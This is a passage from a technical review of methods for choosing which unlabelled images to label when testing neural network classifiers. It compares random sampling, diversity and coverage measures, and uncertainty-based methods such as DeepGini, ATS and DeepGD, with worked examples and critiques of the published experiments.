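| Uncertainty | Gini, entropy | Those with the least decisive output probabilities |
| Diversity | Neuron coverage (NC), k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | Those that activate the widest range of the network's neurons |
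| Diversity | Geometric diversity (GD), standard deviation (STD) | A set with widely spread feature vectors |
| Surprise | LSA, DSA | Those whose inner-layer activations look unusual compared with the training data |
| Sampling | Random, CES, DeepEST | A uniform draw; a set distributed like the pool; an adaptive sample |
| Clustering | MCP, PACE | Those near boundaries between classes; representatives of each cluster |
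| Hybrid | DeepReduce, DAT | A small set that matches the pool's coverage and distribution; a mix of uncertain and random images |

The experiments use budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels in 30 settings, each pairing a network with a pool. Eight settings are regression tasks that predict steering angles. The other 22 are classification: seven use MNIST, seven Android apps and eight film reviews. None uses CIFAR-10. Four of the MNIST settings alter the pool, for example by mixing in corrupted digits, so only three use the ordinary test images. An average over the 22 settings therefore gives limited information about image classifiers, and the three ordinary MNIST settings are often more relevant.

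Zhang and colleagues ran random sampling and the other methods that involve chance only three times and averaged the results. The multiples of 0.25 in their MNIST counts may therefore come from rounding the average at each budget, not from single draws. Their statistical test has only four values per method in each setting, one for each budget.

They also categorize random sampling inconsistently. They list it under sampling in their table of methods, but in their findings they group it with geometric diversity and standard deviation as a method that encourages diversity. Their advice to use diverse images for estimating accuracy therefore rests partly on the success of random sampling, which does nothing to spread images apart.

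### What a fair comparison needs

Three runs are too few to measure how well random sampling performs. On the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, labelling 100 random inputs finds 17 mispredictions on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The average of three runs is typically off by 2.2, or 13%. On the accurate LeNet-5 that Zhang and colleagues used, 100 random inputs contain 1.3 mispredictions on average, and the three-run average is typically off by half of that. Reducing the typical error to 5% takes about 20 runs on the CIFAR-10 network and 300 on the LeNet-5.

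Repeated runs of random sampling take almost no time in an experiment, because the researchers already have all the labels. Drawing 200 images in each of the seven MNIST settings took Zhang and colleagues 0.15 seconds in total. For mispredictions, researchers could skip the runs and use the exact expected value, np. A selection method that involves chance also needs repeated runs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran DeepGD ten times, and with 100 labels on the 12-layer network its fault detection rate ranged from 57% to 62%.

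Researchers should report the absolute gap between a method and random sampling alongside the ratio, because a method with a higher ratio can find fewer extra errors. Finding five mispredictions where random sampling finds one is a fivefold improvement but gives the tester only four more errors to study, whereas finding 34 instead of 17 is a twofold improvement that gives 17 more.

The classifier's accuracy affects both numbers. With 100 labels, a perfect selector would beat random sampling by a factor of 76 on the accurate LeNet-5 but only 8 on the undertrained one. A ratio measured on an undertrained network is therefore a poor guide to the ratio on a network that someone would deploy.

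## Does choosing a diverse set of images find more faults than choosing at random?

Diversity-based selection needs a measure of how much the images in a set differ from one another. The most common is geometric diversity, which researchers had used to pick varied training sets before Aghababaeyan and colleagues adapted it to testing neural networks. It is calculated from the images alone, so the tester needs neither the classifier nor its outputs. Some methods, including DeepGD, combine it with the classifier's output probabilities, so their results don't show what diversity achieves on its own.

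### Geometric diversity

Geometric diversity starts from the images' feature vectors, usually taken from VGG-16, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To score a set, a tester then takes two steps:

1. Compute the inner product of every pair of vectors in the set, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives a square table with one row and one column per image.
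2. Take the determinant of the table.

If V is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the set S, then

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ).

The determinant equals the squared volume of the box, usually slanted, whose edges are the feature vectors. For two images, the box is a parallelogram.

Suppose there are only two features, and images A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each vector's inner product with itself is 1, and their inner product with each other is 0, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. Now replace B with image C, whose vector is (0.9, 0.1). Its inner product with itself is 0.82 and with A it is 0.9, so the determinant is 1 × 0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.01. This pair scores a hundredth of what A and B score because A and C are nearly identical on these two features.

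Adding an image multiplies the score by the squared distance from its vector to the space spanned by the earlier vectors. The score therefore falls close to zero if the new image nearly copies a chosen one or if its features are a blend of several chosen images' features. The farthest-candidate rule of adaptive random testing is cruder because it checks only the distance to the nearest chosen input.

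For sets of a hundred images or more, the determinant can be too large for a computer to represent, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm. In an example from their DeepGD paper, a set of similar images scores 13.20 and a more varied set scores 18.28. If those are natural logarithms, the varied set's determinant is about 160 times as large.

Two images with identical features make the determinant zero however varied the rest of the set is, so the tester has to delete duplicates first. The score is also zero for any set with more images than features, such as 513 images with 512 features each, just as three vectors in a plane enclose no volume. For larger sets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest taking the features from the deepest layer of VGG-16 that has enough independent features. The determinant also responds more to direction than to distance. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.5,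 0) point the same way, so they score zero even though they are as far apart as many pairs of different images.

Scoring one set of images is quick, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 images from 10,000. A selection method can't score them all, so it has to settle for a good set that may not be the best. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* describes the computation required as a major limitation of most diversity-based methods.

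### Standard deviation and compression distance

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared geometric diversity with two alternatives. One takes the standard deviation of each feature over the set and measures the length of the vector these form. It takes little compute, but it can score two tight groups higher than an even spread. With one feature, four images at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, while images at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 have 0.37, although the first set contains just two distinct images.

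The other is normalized compression distance, which uses an ordinary file compressor. If two images compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,050 bytes together, the second adds little new information, and the distance is (1,050 − 1,000)/1,000 = 0.05. If they compress to 1,950 bytes together, the distance is 0.95. A longer formula extends this to whole sets.

To check all three measures, the researchers built sets of 100 images from one class, then swapped in images from a second class, a third, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step, and standard deviation mostly rose, with small dips. Compression distance stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 and took about an hour per set to compute, so they dropped it.

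A random set of 100 CIFAR-10 images has less than a one in 3,000 chance of missing at least one of the ten classes, so covering every class is an easy test. To improve on random sampling, a tester needs a measure that detects much finer differences between images.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage measures diversity inside the classifier under test. Pei and colleagues introduced it in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, the units that make up its layers, whose output rises above a threshold for at least one test image. In their experiments, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons, depending on the network, which seemed to leave much of the networks' behaviour untested.

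*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews the refinements that followed. The best known, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Each image reaches at most one section per neuron, so 100 images can cover at most 10% of the sections when k = 1,000.

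Neuron coverage is an imperfect analogue of code coverage. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line of code they never run, but every neuron in a network takes part in every prediction, including "uncovered" neurons, whose output only stayed low.

Experiments also counted against the idea. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with robustness, a network's resistance to small changes in its inputs, and found either no significant correlation or a weak negative one. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found no moderate or strong positive correlation between five coverage criteria and a set's share of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. For a sixth criterion, tested on 200 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was −0.54, so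 sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of the images that cause errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that generating test images to raise coverage exposes fewer defects than generating them with the network's gradients, which show how to change an image to cause an error.

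Research on coverage has continued, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

### Do more diverse sets contain more faults?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether each of the two kinds of diversity is linked to finding more faults. They used two networks each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, one on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes) and one on SVHN (photographed house numbers). For each of these six pairs of network and dataset, they drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They scored every set for diversity and coverage, and counted each cluster of mispredicted images as one fault.

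They then computed Spearman correlations, which compare how the sets rank by diversity with how they rank by number of faults. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, so the most diverse set has the most faults, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Measure | Positive and statistically significant correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 |
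| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |

Five other coverage criteria had between zero and four. This is the main evidence for preferring geometric diversity to coverage, and it is fairly convincing as a comparison between the two.

The correlations were small, at roughly 0.25 to 0.39. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* classes anything under 0.4 as low. Squaring the correlations shows that diversity accounts for 6% to 15% of the variation in the fault rankings. If a tester took two of these random sets and guessed that the more diverse one contained more faults, the guess would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

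On the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, 100 random images reveal about 14 faults. For sets of that size, the correlation between diversity and the number of faults revealed was 0.29. A rough calculation, assuming bell-shaped scores, suggests that the most diverse of 60 random sets would reveal about two more faults than the average set.

The results are also more uniform than they should be. With only 60 sets, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.3 is typically off by about 0.13, so around ten of the 30 correlations should have missed statistical significance by chance, but all 30 were significant. The networks on one dataset may have shared random sets, which would explain some of the uniformity but probably not all. A replication by another group would help.

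A larger gap in the evidence is that every set in the experiment was a random sample. A selection method would look for sets far more diverse than these, and a weak trend among random sets may or may not continue that far. Aghababaeyan and colleagues say they did not study how to use their measures for selection.

### The direct comparison with random sampling

Zhang and colleagues used the measures to choose the images. The table shows their results averaged over four labelling budgets (mean 125 labels), for the seven MNIST settings and for all 30 settings.

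| Selection | MNIST: mispredictions | MNIST: clusters | All settings: mispredictions | All settings: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.1 | 3.0 | 21.6 | 4.01 |
| Geometric diversity | 14.1 | 2.9 | 21.8 | 3.95 |
| Standard deviation | 13.6 | 2.8 | 21.4 | 3.86 |
| Neuron coverage | 6.0 | 1.2 | 23.9 | 4.79 |

Geometric diversity and random sampling performed about equally well. Geometric diversity found more mispredictions in 16 of the 30 settings, and random sampling found more in the other 14.

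Even the widest gap between geometric diversity and random sampling seems to be mostly luck. On a pool of Android apps, half of them from a second collection, geometric diversity found 21.5 mispredictions and random sampling found 14.25. The classifier gets 15.5% of that pool wrong, so the expected number for random sampling (the sample size times the error rate) is 19.4, and the three random runs came out low. On MNIST mixed with corrupted digits, random sampling found 14.25 and geometric diversity found 10.25, but the expected number for random sampling is 9.9, so the random runs came out high.

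Neuron coverage did much worse than random sampling on MNIST. In one of the seven pools, half the images were adversarial, and the classifier got 50% of the pool wrong. Random sampling found 61 mispredictions in that pool and neuron coverage found 1.75. The network would make about that many errors on the same number of ordinary digits, so neuron coverage must have selected almost no adversarial images.

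The steering-angle settings are an exception. In these settings, a prediction counts as wrong if it misses the correct angle by more than a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage found 66 mispredictions on average and random sampling found 38, which is why neuron coverage leads in the columns for all settings.

The study includes no such test on CIFAR-10, where Aghababaeyan and colleagues found two of their six sets of correlations. As a rough guide, 100 random images on the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network contain 17 mispredictions, which fall into about 14 faults. A diverse set with the same number of mispredictions could cover at most 17 faults, one per misprediction. Finding more faults would require more mispredictions, and spreading images over VGG-16's feature space doesn't ensure that, because VGG-16's features contain no information about where the classifier goes wrong.

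Random samples are also fairly diverse. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) grouped the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into clusters and found that 40 was the best number, so 40 images, one per cluster, represented the variety of the whole set. If those clusters were equal in size, a random sample of 100 images would include images from about 37 of them. A random sample would miss more clusters if the grouping were finer, and the clusters of mispredicted images are much finer than these.

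### Spreading tests out or aiming them

In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that testers of classifiers should aim directly at misclassification rather than diversity. Exploring widely makes sense for large programs, where a bug can sit anywhere among the pointers, data structures and function calls. A tester who wants one specific kind of bug can do better by directing the search. For example, to find two threads that interfere with each other, a directed testing tool steers towards code that can run at the same time. A classifier is a simple program made of a few numerical operations, and testers look for one kind of failure in it, a wrong class with the largest output.

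The simplest of their six measures is the margin, which is the largest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right class. If a network gives a handwritten 7 a raw score of 5.0 for "7" and its next-highest score, 4.2, for "1", the margin is −0.8. A positive margin means the image is misclassified, so the images with the highest margins come first.

Wang and colleagues made altered copies of labelled test images by rotating, blurring, shifting and so on, then used each measure to pick the copy most likely to cause an error. That copy became the starting point for the next round. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a network with 67.7% accuracy got only 3.1% of the images right after one round guided by the margin, and 7.3% after one guided by a recent diversity measure. After three rounds, it got 0.05% and 0.92% right. When the alterations were too small for a person to notice,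 the diversity measures found hardly any errors, and the gradient-based versions of the directed measures were close to ten times as effective.

This is strong evidence for the task studied, but selecting images from an unlabelled pool is a different task. The margin is easy to compute for an altered copy of a labelled 7, because the right class is still 7. When the right class isn't known, the tester can substitute the class that the network predicts. The margin then measures how close the runner-up came, which is a form of uncertainty and so misses confident errors. The diversity measures in the experiment also differed from geometric diversity. Two of them compare a copy's activations with those of its original, and ATS had to rank the copies of one image at a time instead of choosing from a pool.

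The main argument against Wang and colleagues is that studies should count faults instead of mispredictions, because a method that only targets likely errors can keep exposing the same problem. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument and don't claim that diversity is useless. They note that tests drawn from only one group of people would miss a classifier's bias against another.

Zhang and colleagues found this duplication in some pools. On one set of film reviews, the 125 or so reviews with the highest Gini scores contained 63 mispredictions, which fell into only 3.0 clusters on average. Random sampling found 18 mispredictions in 3.75 clusters. On the MNIST pools, however, the most uncertain images contained more mispredictions than a random sample and also covered more clusters.

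## How do adaptive methods use the model's own outputs to choose?

Unlike measures of geometric diversity, a classifier's own outputs contain some information about where it goes wrong. Collecting them only requires running the classifier once on each image in the pool. Adaptive methods turn these outputs into a score that is high when a misprediction looks likely. Some also have a rule to stop the chosen images from resembling one another.

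### Signals of a likely misprediction

The most widely used signal is the Gini score, one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities:

Gini(x) = 1 − Σ p_c(x)²,

where p_c(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to class c for image x. If an image gets 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9", its score is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If it gets 0.98 and 0.02, the score is about 0.04. With ten classes the highest possible score is 0.9, when every class gets 0.1. The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random with the classifier's probabilities would differ. DeepGini, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues survey, simply ranks the pool by this score, and the tester labels the top n images.

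Two other uncertainty measures use the same outputs. MaxP is one minus the largest probability. The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, so a small margin means an uncertain prediction. These measures don't always rank inputs in the same order as the Gini score.

| Output probabilities | Gini score | MaxP | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5, and 0.1 for each of five other classes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
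| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The Gini score ranks the image with six possible classes first, the margin ranks the image with the even split first, and MaxP ranks them equally. With only two classes, all three signals give the same ranking.

If the probabilities were accurate, MaxP would equal the chance of a misprediction, and no other ranking could find more mispredictions on average. But real networks are often wrong with high confidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, add that the margin is often small even on images the network classifies correctly, so a tester can use up labels on them without finding errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues warn that the outputs of a poorly trained network are unreliable, which matters for their own undertrained networks.

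Some signals require more than one run per image. Several of the 11 uncertainty scores that Hu and colleagues list use dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons on each run. If 20 runs on one image give "cat" 14 times and other classes six times, the variation ratio is 1 − 14/20 = 0.3. Nearest neighbour smoothing instead averages an image's output probabilities with those of similar images before calculating the uncertainty, so one odd output counts for less.

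Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses the network's inner layers instead of its output probabilities. It compares an image x with the training images in three steps:

1. Find a, the training image closest to x among those in the class that the network predicts for x.
2. Find b, the training image closest to a among those in any other class.
3. Divide the distance from x to a by the distance from a to b.

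If the network predicts "1" for a digit that lies 2 units from the nearest training 1, and that training image lies 8 units from the nearest training image of another class, the DSA is 0.25, which suggests the prediction is correct. A digit 6 units from the same training image scores 0.75. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* describes high-scoring images as atypical for their predicted class yet close to other classes. DSA can flag a confident misprediction if the image's activations are unusual, but the tester needs the training data and access to the network's inner layers.

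### Why a ranking by one signal picks similar images

The Gini score, MaxP, the margin and DSA all score each image separately. Similar images usually get similar scores, so if an ambiguous image of a 4 is near the top of the list, its near copies are probably there too. Choosing some of these copies doesn't lower the scores of the others.

Suppose the budget is three labels, and the pool contains three nearly identical 4s that could be 9s, with Gini scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49, and a 3 that could be an 8, with a score of 0.45. Ranking by Gini score selects the three 4s. The tester has probably found one fault three times if the model gets all three wrong, and has probably learned little from the last two labels if it gets all three right.

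How varied the most uncertain inputs are depends on the pool. When a network's errors are spread across many pairs of classes, these inputs are already fairly varied. That may be why they covered more clusters than random samples on the MNIST pools of the previous section, but fewer on one set of film reviews.

### Adaptive Test Selection

ATS, the method from *Adaptive test selection for deep neural networks*, uses only the classifier's outputs to avoid this repetition. It treats the output vector as a clue to the kind of error an image would expose. For example, if the classifier gives an unlabelled image probabilities of 0.55 for "4" and 0.43 for "9", the most likely error is that the image is a 9 misclassified as a 4.

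The method works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on every image in the pool and keep each image's three largest outputs.
2. Project these three numbers onto a plane and map the result to a set of intervals, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the image's fault pattern.
3. Combine the fault patterns of the images already chosen into the part of the plane that the set covers.
4. For each remaining image, measure how much of its pattern lies outside that part.
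5. Add an image with a large new part and a high uncertainty score, update the coverage, and repeat from step 4 until the set has n images.

If C(x) is what image x covers and C(S) is what the chosen set S covers, the gain from adding x is

gain(x) = size of C(x) \ C(S),

where the backslash means "the part of C(x) that is not in C(S)".

In a simplified version with two outputs instead of three, each pair of classes has its own line, and each image covers an interval 0.1 wide on that line, centred on the probability of its runner-up class. For example, a 4 already in the set with a probability of 0.45 for "9" covers 0.40 to 0.50 on the 4–9 line.

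| Candidate | Interval | New part | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, with 0.43 for "9" | 0.38 to 0.48 on the 4–9 line | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 3, with 0.30 for "8" | 0.25 to 0.35 on the 3–8 line | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Ranking by the Gini score would select the 4 next, but a method that chooses by gain selects the 3, because the gain for the 3 is five times as large.

ATS resembles adaptive random testing in comparing each candidate with the tests already chosen, but it measures how much the classifier's outputs differ. Two badly written fours can have the same output probabilities for different reasons, for instance because one is tilted and the other has a closed top. ATS would treat the second as a repeat, though the two might be far apart in VGG-16's feature space.

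ATS also takes more computation than a ranking, because every step compares all the remaining images with the chosen set. Selecting 100 images from 10,000 takes about 995,000 comparisons. *CAFD* left ATS out of its experiments partly for this reason. ATS is partly random, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran it ten times and averaged the results.

### DeepGD

ATS builds a set one image at a time and never removes an image it has added. DeepGD searches over complete sets, so it can replace an image that later turns out to be redundant. It scores each set on two objectives, the mean Gini score of its images and their geometric diversity in the VGG-16 feature space.

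The search uses NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and changes them at random, and lets the best survive into the next round, called a generation. In DeepGD, each candidate solution is a set of n different images:

1. Draw 700 random sets of n images.
2. Combine pairs of sets to make new ones (crossover).
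3. Replace a few images in the new sets (mutation).
4. Score the new sets on both objectives and keep the better ones from the old and new populations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 generations.

That means scoring roughly 210,000 sets, a tiny share of those possible. The search therefore has to find promising sets quickly, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues designed their own crossover and mutation operators.

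In crossover, the algorithm sorts the images in both parent sets by Gini score, highest first, and picks a random cutting point. If the cut falls after the 60th of 100 images, one new set gets the 60 most uncertain images of one parent and the 40 most uncertain of the other. The leftover images form a second set, which probably won't be kept unless mutation improves it. If an image appears twice in a new set, the algorithm replaces the copy with a random image. Standard crossover skips the sorting, so it mixes certain and uncertain images in both new sets.

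**Mutation.** The algorithm takes the 2% of images in a set with the lowest Gini scores, finds the half that add least to the set's diversity, and replaces them with random images from outside the set. An image's contribution is the set's geometric diversity minus the diversity without that image. In a set of 100, the algorithm compares two images and replaces one. In an example from the DeepGD paper, the two least uncertain images have Gini scores of 70% and 71%, and their contributions to diversity are 60 and 10. The algorithm replaces the second image, even though it is slightly more uncertain.

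The replacement is random, so a mutation can make the set worse, and step 4 then tends to remove that set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left diversity out of the crossover because computing the determinant for every new set takes too long. They set the mutation rate to 70%, far above the usual recommendation, because lower rates gave poorer results in unpublished preliminary experiments.

### Choosing one set from many

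A search with two objectives produces a Pareto front rather than one best set. The front contains the sets that no other set beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. One set on the front may have high uncertainty but repetitive inputs, while another has more variety but less uncertainty.

DeepGD picks the knee point, a compromise between the two. It combines the highest mean Gini score and the highest diversity found anywhere on the front into an ideal point, which usually no single set reaches, and then takes the set closest to it:

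distance(S) = √( (GD_max − GD(S))² + (Gini_max − Gini(S))² ).

The published formula doesn't put the two scores on the same scale, which could matter a lot. With ten classes, a mean Gini score can't exceed 0.9, but in an example from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, the logarithm of geometric diversity differed by about 5 between two sets of only four images. The table shows three invented sets.

| Set | Mean Gini score | Log diversity | Distance, raw scores | Distance, both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
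|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 300 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.55 | 304 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.45 | 306 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

With raw scores, the formula selects C, the most diverse set, almost regardless of the Gini scores. With rescaled scores, it selects B, the kind of compromise a knee point should give. Unless the software rescales the scores first, DeepGD's final choice strongly favours diversity. The model would probably still be quite uncertain about the chosen images, because both the crossover and the mutation favour images with high Gini scores.

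### What the ablation tests

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested four variants of DeepGD, each with one operator changed, with 100 labels on two networks. The table shows the fault detection rates.

| Version | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | CIFAR-10, 12-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 39.6% | 59.7% |
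| Standard crossover, without sorting | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Standard mutation, replacing random images | 32.5% | 49.0% |
| Mutation using only the Gini score | 38.0% | 52.0% |
| Mutation using only diversity | 37.0% | 52.5% |

Both pools contain more than 100 faults, so with 100 labels one percentage point equals one fault. On CIFAR-10, DeepGD found about 6 to 11 more faults than the variants, a substantial gain from changing the search alone. On Fashion-MNIST, it led the two mutations that use a single score by only 1.6 to 2.6 faults. The variants' rates are all whole or half points, which suggests one or two runs of each. DeepGD's rate on CIFAR-10 varied by five points over ten runs, so the small differences on Fashion-MNIST could easily be chance.

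Every variant in the ablation kept both objectives, so the ablation supports the design of the operators but doesn't measure how much the diversity objective adds to uncertainty. Running the same search with the mean Gini score as its only objective would be equivalent to ranking by Gini score, since the set with the highest mean is the top n images. The comparison between DeepGD and DeepGini is therefore the closest test of what diversity adds.

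### Class boundaries and nearest neighbours

MCP, one of the clustering methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, avoids repetition with less computation. It groups the pool by each image's two most probable classes, in order, so images with "4" first and "9" second form one group. It then draws evenly from the groups, starting with the images whose top two probabilities are closest. Ten classes give up to 90 groups, so a budget of 100 labels allows about one image from each.

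Drawing evenly from the boundaries guarantees variety, but it treats them all as equally important. A digit classifier may often confuse fours with nines and almost never confuse zeros with ones, yet MCP would still take images from the 0–1 group if there are any. The selection also depends on the budget, so a tester who later gets money for more labels can't just continue down a list. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, left MCP out of their ranking experiments because it doesn't rank the whole pool.

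DATIS, short for Distance-Aware Test Input Selection, checks the classifier's prediction against the labels of similar training images. For an image x, it finds the nearest training images and calculates how strongly they support each class. Its score, which *CAFD* sets out, is

DATIS(x) = support for the best-supported other class / support for the predicted class.

Suppose that seven of the ten nearest training images are fours and three are nines, and each counts equally. If the classifier predicts "4", the score is 3/7, or 0.43. If it predicts "9", the score is 7/3, or 2.33, even if the classifier's output for "9" is 0.99. Unlike the Gini score, DATIS can therefore flag a confident misprediction. It can't do so if the network places the image closest to training images of the same wrong class. After ranking the pool, DATIS removes redundant images.

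### Selectors from 2026

Newer methods mostly combine uncertainty with an image's position in feature space, either to make DeepGD's idea faster or to improve the signal.

*SETS A Simple yet Effective DNN Test Selection Approach* (2026) keeps DeepGD's two goals but drops the genetic search. It first narrows the pool to the most uncertain images, then builds the set greedily, adding whichever image improves it most at each step. With 300 candidates and a budget of 100, it would evaluate about 25,000 additions, compared with DeepGD's 210,000 whole sets. In tests on eight network-dataset pairs, SETS ran 43 times as fast as existing approaches on average.

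GIST-NJU's *SETS* code repository lets the tester choose between the Gini score and MaxP for uncertainty, and between geometric diversity and standard deviation for variety. Narrowing the pool at the start removes images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, however unusual they look. DeepGD can in principle keep such images for their diversity, although its mutation step targets images with low Gini scores.

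Li and colleagues improve the signal instead. Their method, DuFP, distinguishes two reasons to doubt a prediction. An image is ambiguous if it lies between two classes, and atypical if it lies far from the training images of its predicted class. A measure of ambiguity alone can miss an atypical image that is far from every class but a little closer to one of them.

DuFP takes its features from the network's last layer before the output. For each class c, it finds the distance r_c from the image to the k-th nearest training image of that class, where k is a fixed share of the class. With a share of 1% and 5,000 training images per class, as in CIFAR-10, that is the 50th nearest. A short distance means that training images of the class are dense around the image. DuFP estimates the density from this distance and calculates two scores:

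- ambiguity, the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class
- atypicality, one divided by the density of the predicted class.

Li and colleagues take the logarithms of the ambiguity and atypicality scores, rescale each to run from 0 to 1 across the pool, and add them with adjustable weights. When the classes have equal numbers of training images, the densities depend only on the distances, and the rescaling removes all the constants, including the number of features. This leaves log(r_predicted / r_rival) for ambiguity and log(r_predicted) for atypicality. DuFP is then close to a softened version of DSA, which also divides one distance by another but uses the nearest neighbour instead of the k-th.

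| Image | Distance to predicted class | Distance to rival class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two classes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Far from both | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| Typical | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

In this invented example, the ambiguity score ranks the image between two classes first, and the atypicality score ranks the distant image first. Both rank the typical image last. But DuFP still scores each image independently of the others chosen, so, like DeepGini, it can fill a small budget with near copies.

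Liu and colleagues' method, NCIP, measures instability during training by comparing the probabilities from 30 saved versions of the network with those from the final network. If an earlier version gave 0.9 and 0.1 and the final one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. NCIP averages these differences, adds a term for a small margin, and ranks the pool by the total.

*CAFD* combines several signals in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Besides output probabilities and distances, it uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, to find the ten concepts that best describe each image. It learns from the training set how often the classifier mispredicts images with each concept. The score therefore comes with a possible explanation, for example that the classifier tends to fail on images with a certain background.

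### What the tester must have

These methods need different levels of access to the classifier and its training data, which limits the choice of method when a third party supplied the classifier.

| Method | Needed besides output probabilities | Choice depends on the other images chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini, MaxP, margin | Nothing | No |
| DSA | Inner layers, training images | No |
| ATS | Nothing | Yes |
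| MCP | Nothing | Yes, through the groups |
| DeepGD, SETS | VGG-16 features of the pool | Yes |
| DATIS | Feature vectors, labelled training images | Yes, when removing redundant images |
| DuFP | Inner layers, labelled training images | No |
| NCIP | Saved versions from training | No |
| *CAFD* | Inner layers, labelled training images, CLIP | No |

Some of these methods use training labels, but none uses labels from the pool during selection, so none can correct a misleading signal along the way.

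Hu and colleagues describe an exception, D-DRT-P, which clusters the pool by image features and picks the most uncertain image from a cluster. If the label shows that the model got the image wrong, D-DRT-P becomes more likely to return to that cluster. This should help a tester find more mispredictions, since these tend to lie close together. It may help much less in finding different faults, because the next misprediction from the same cluster will often have the same cause.

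## How far do adaptive methods beat random sampling at finding faults?

The adaptive methods work in very different ways, but on ordinary test images they find similar numbers of faults. With a small labelling budget, all of them find several times as many as random sampling. Most of that gain comes from choosing images the classifier is uncertain about, and keeping the chosen images varied adds only a little.

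### The DeepGD evaluation

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on six network-dataset pairs, using five networks and four datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN). They compared it with random sampling and eight other methods, running each randomized method ten times. The networks, some of them deliberately undertrained, had accuracies between 82.93% and 88%. The table shows fault detection rates with 100 labels.

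| Dataset and network | Random | DSA | ATS | Gini score | MaxP | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 14% | 35% | 53% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 11% | 37% | 50% | 56% | 52% | 57% |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 12% | 23% | 40% | 28% | 41% | 42% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 13% | 33% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 10% | 34% | 32% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
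| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 11% | 19% | 44% | 43% | 43% | 47% |

One percentage point equals one fault in every row except LeNet-5 on MNIST, where the pool has only 85 known faults. DeepGD found about 34 of them and random sampling about 11.

DeepGD averaged 47% over the six rows, about four times random sampling's 12%. On the 12-layer network, random sampling needed about 500 labels to find as many faults as DeepGD found with 100. The gap is too large to be due to chance.

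MaxP, which uses only the classifier's largest output probability, averaged 44%, so it had about nine tenths of DeepGD's lead over random sampling. DeepGD, which uses a genetic search, found about three more faults per 100 labels than MaxP, and it led the best rival on each network by zero to four faults.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that DeepGD is still the only method they can confidently recommend, because the second-best method changes from network to network. A tester who picked the Gini score for LeNet-1 would find 28 faults instead of 42. The argument is much weaker for MaxP, which was never more than five points behind DeepGD with 100 labels. A tester who always used MaxP would lose little and wouldn't need the VGG-16 features or the search.

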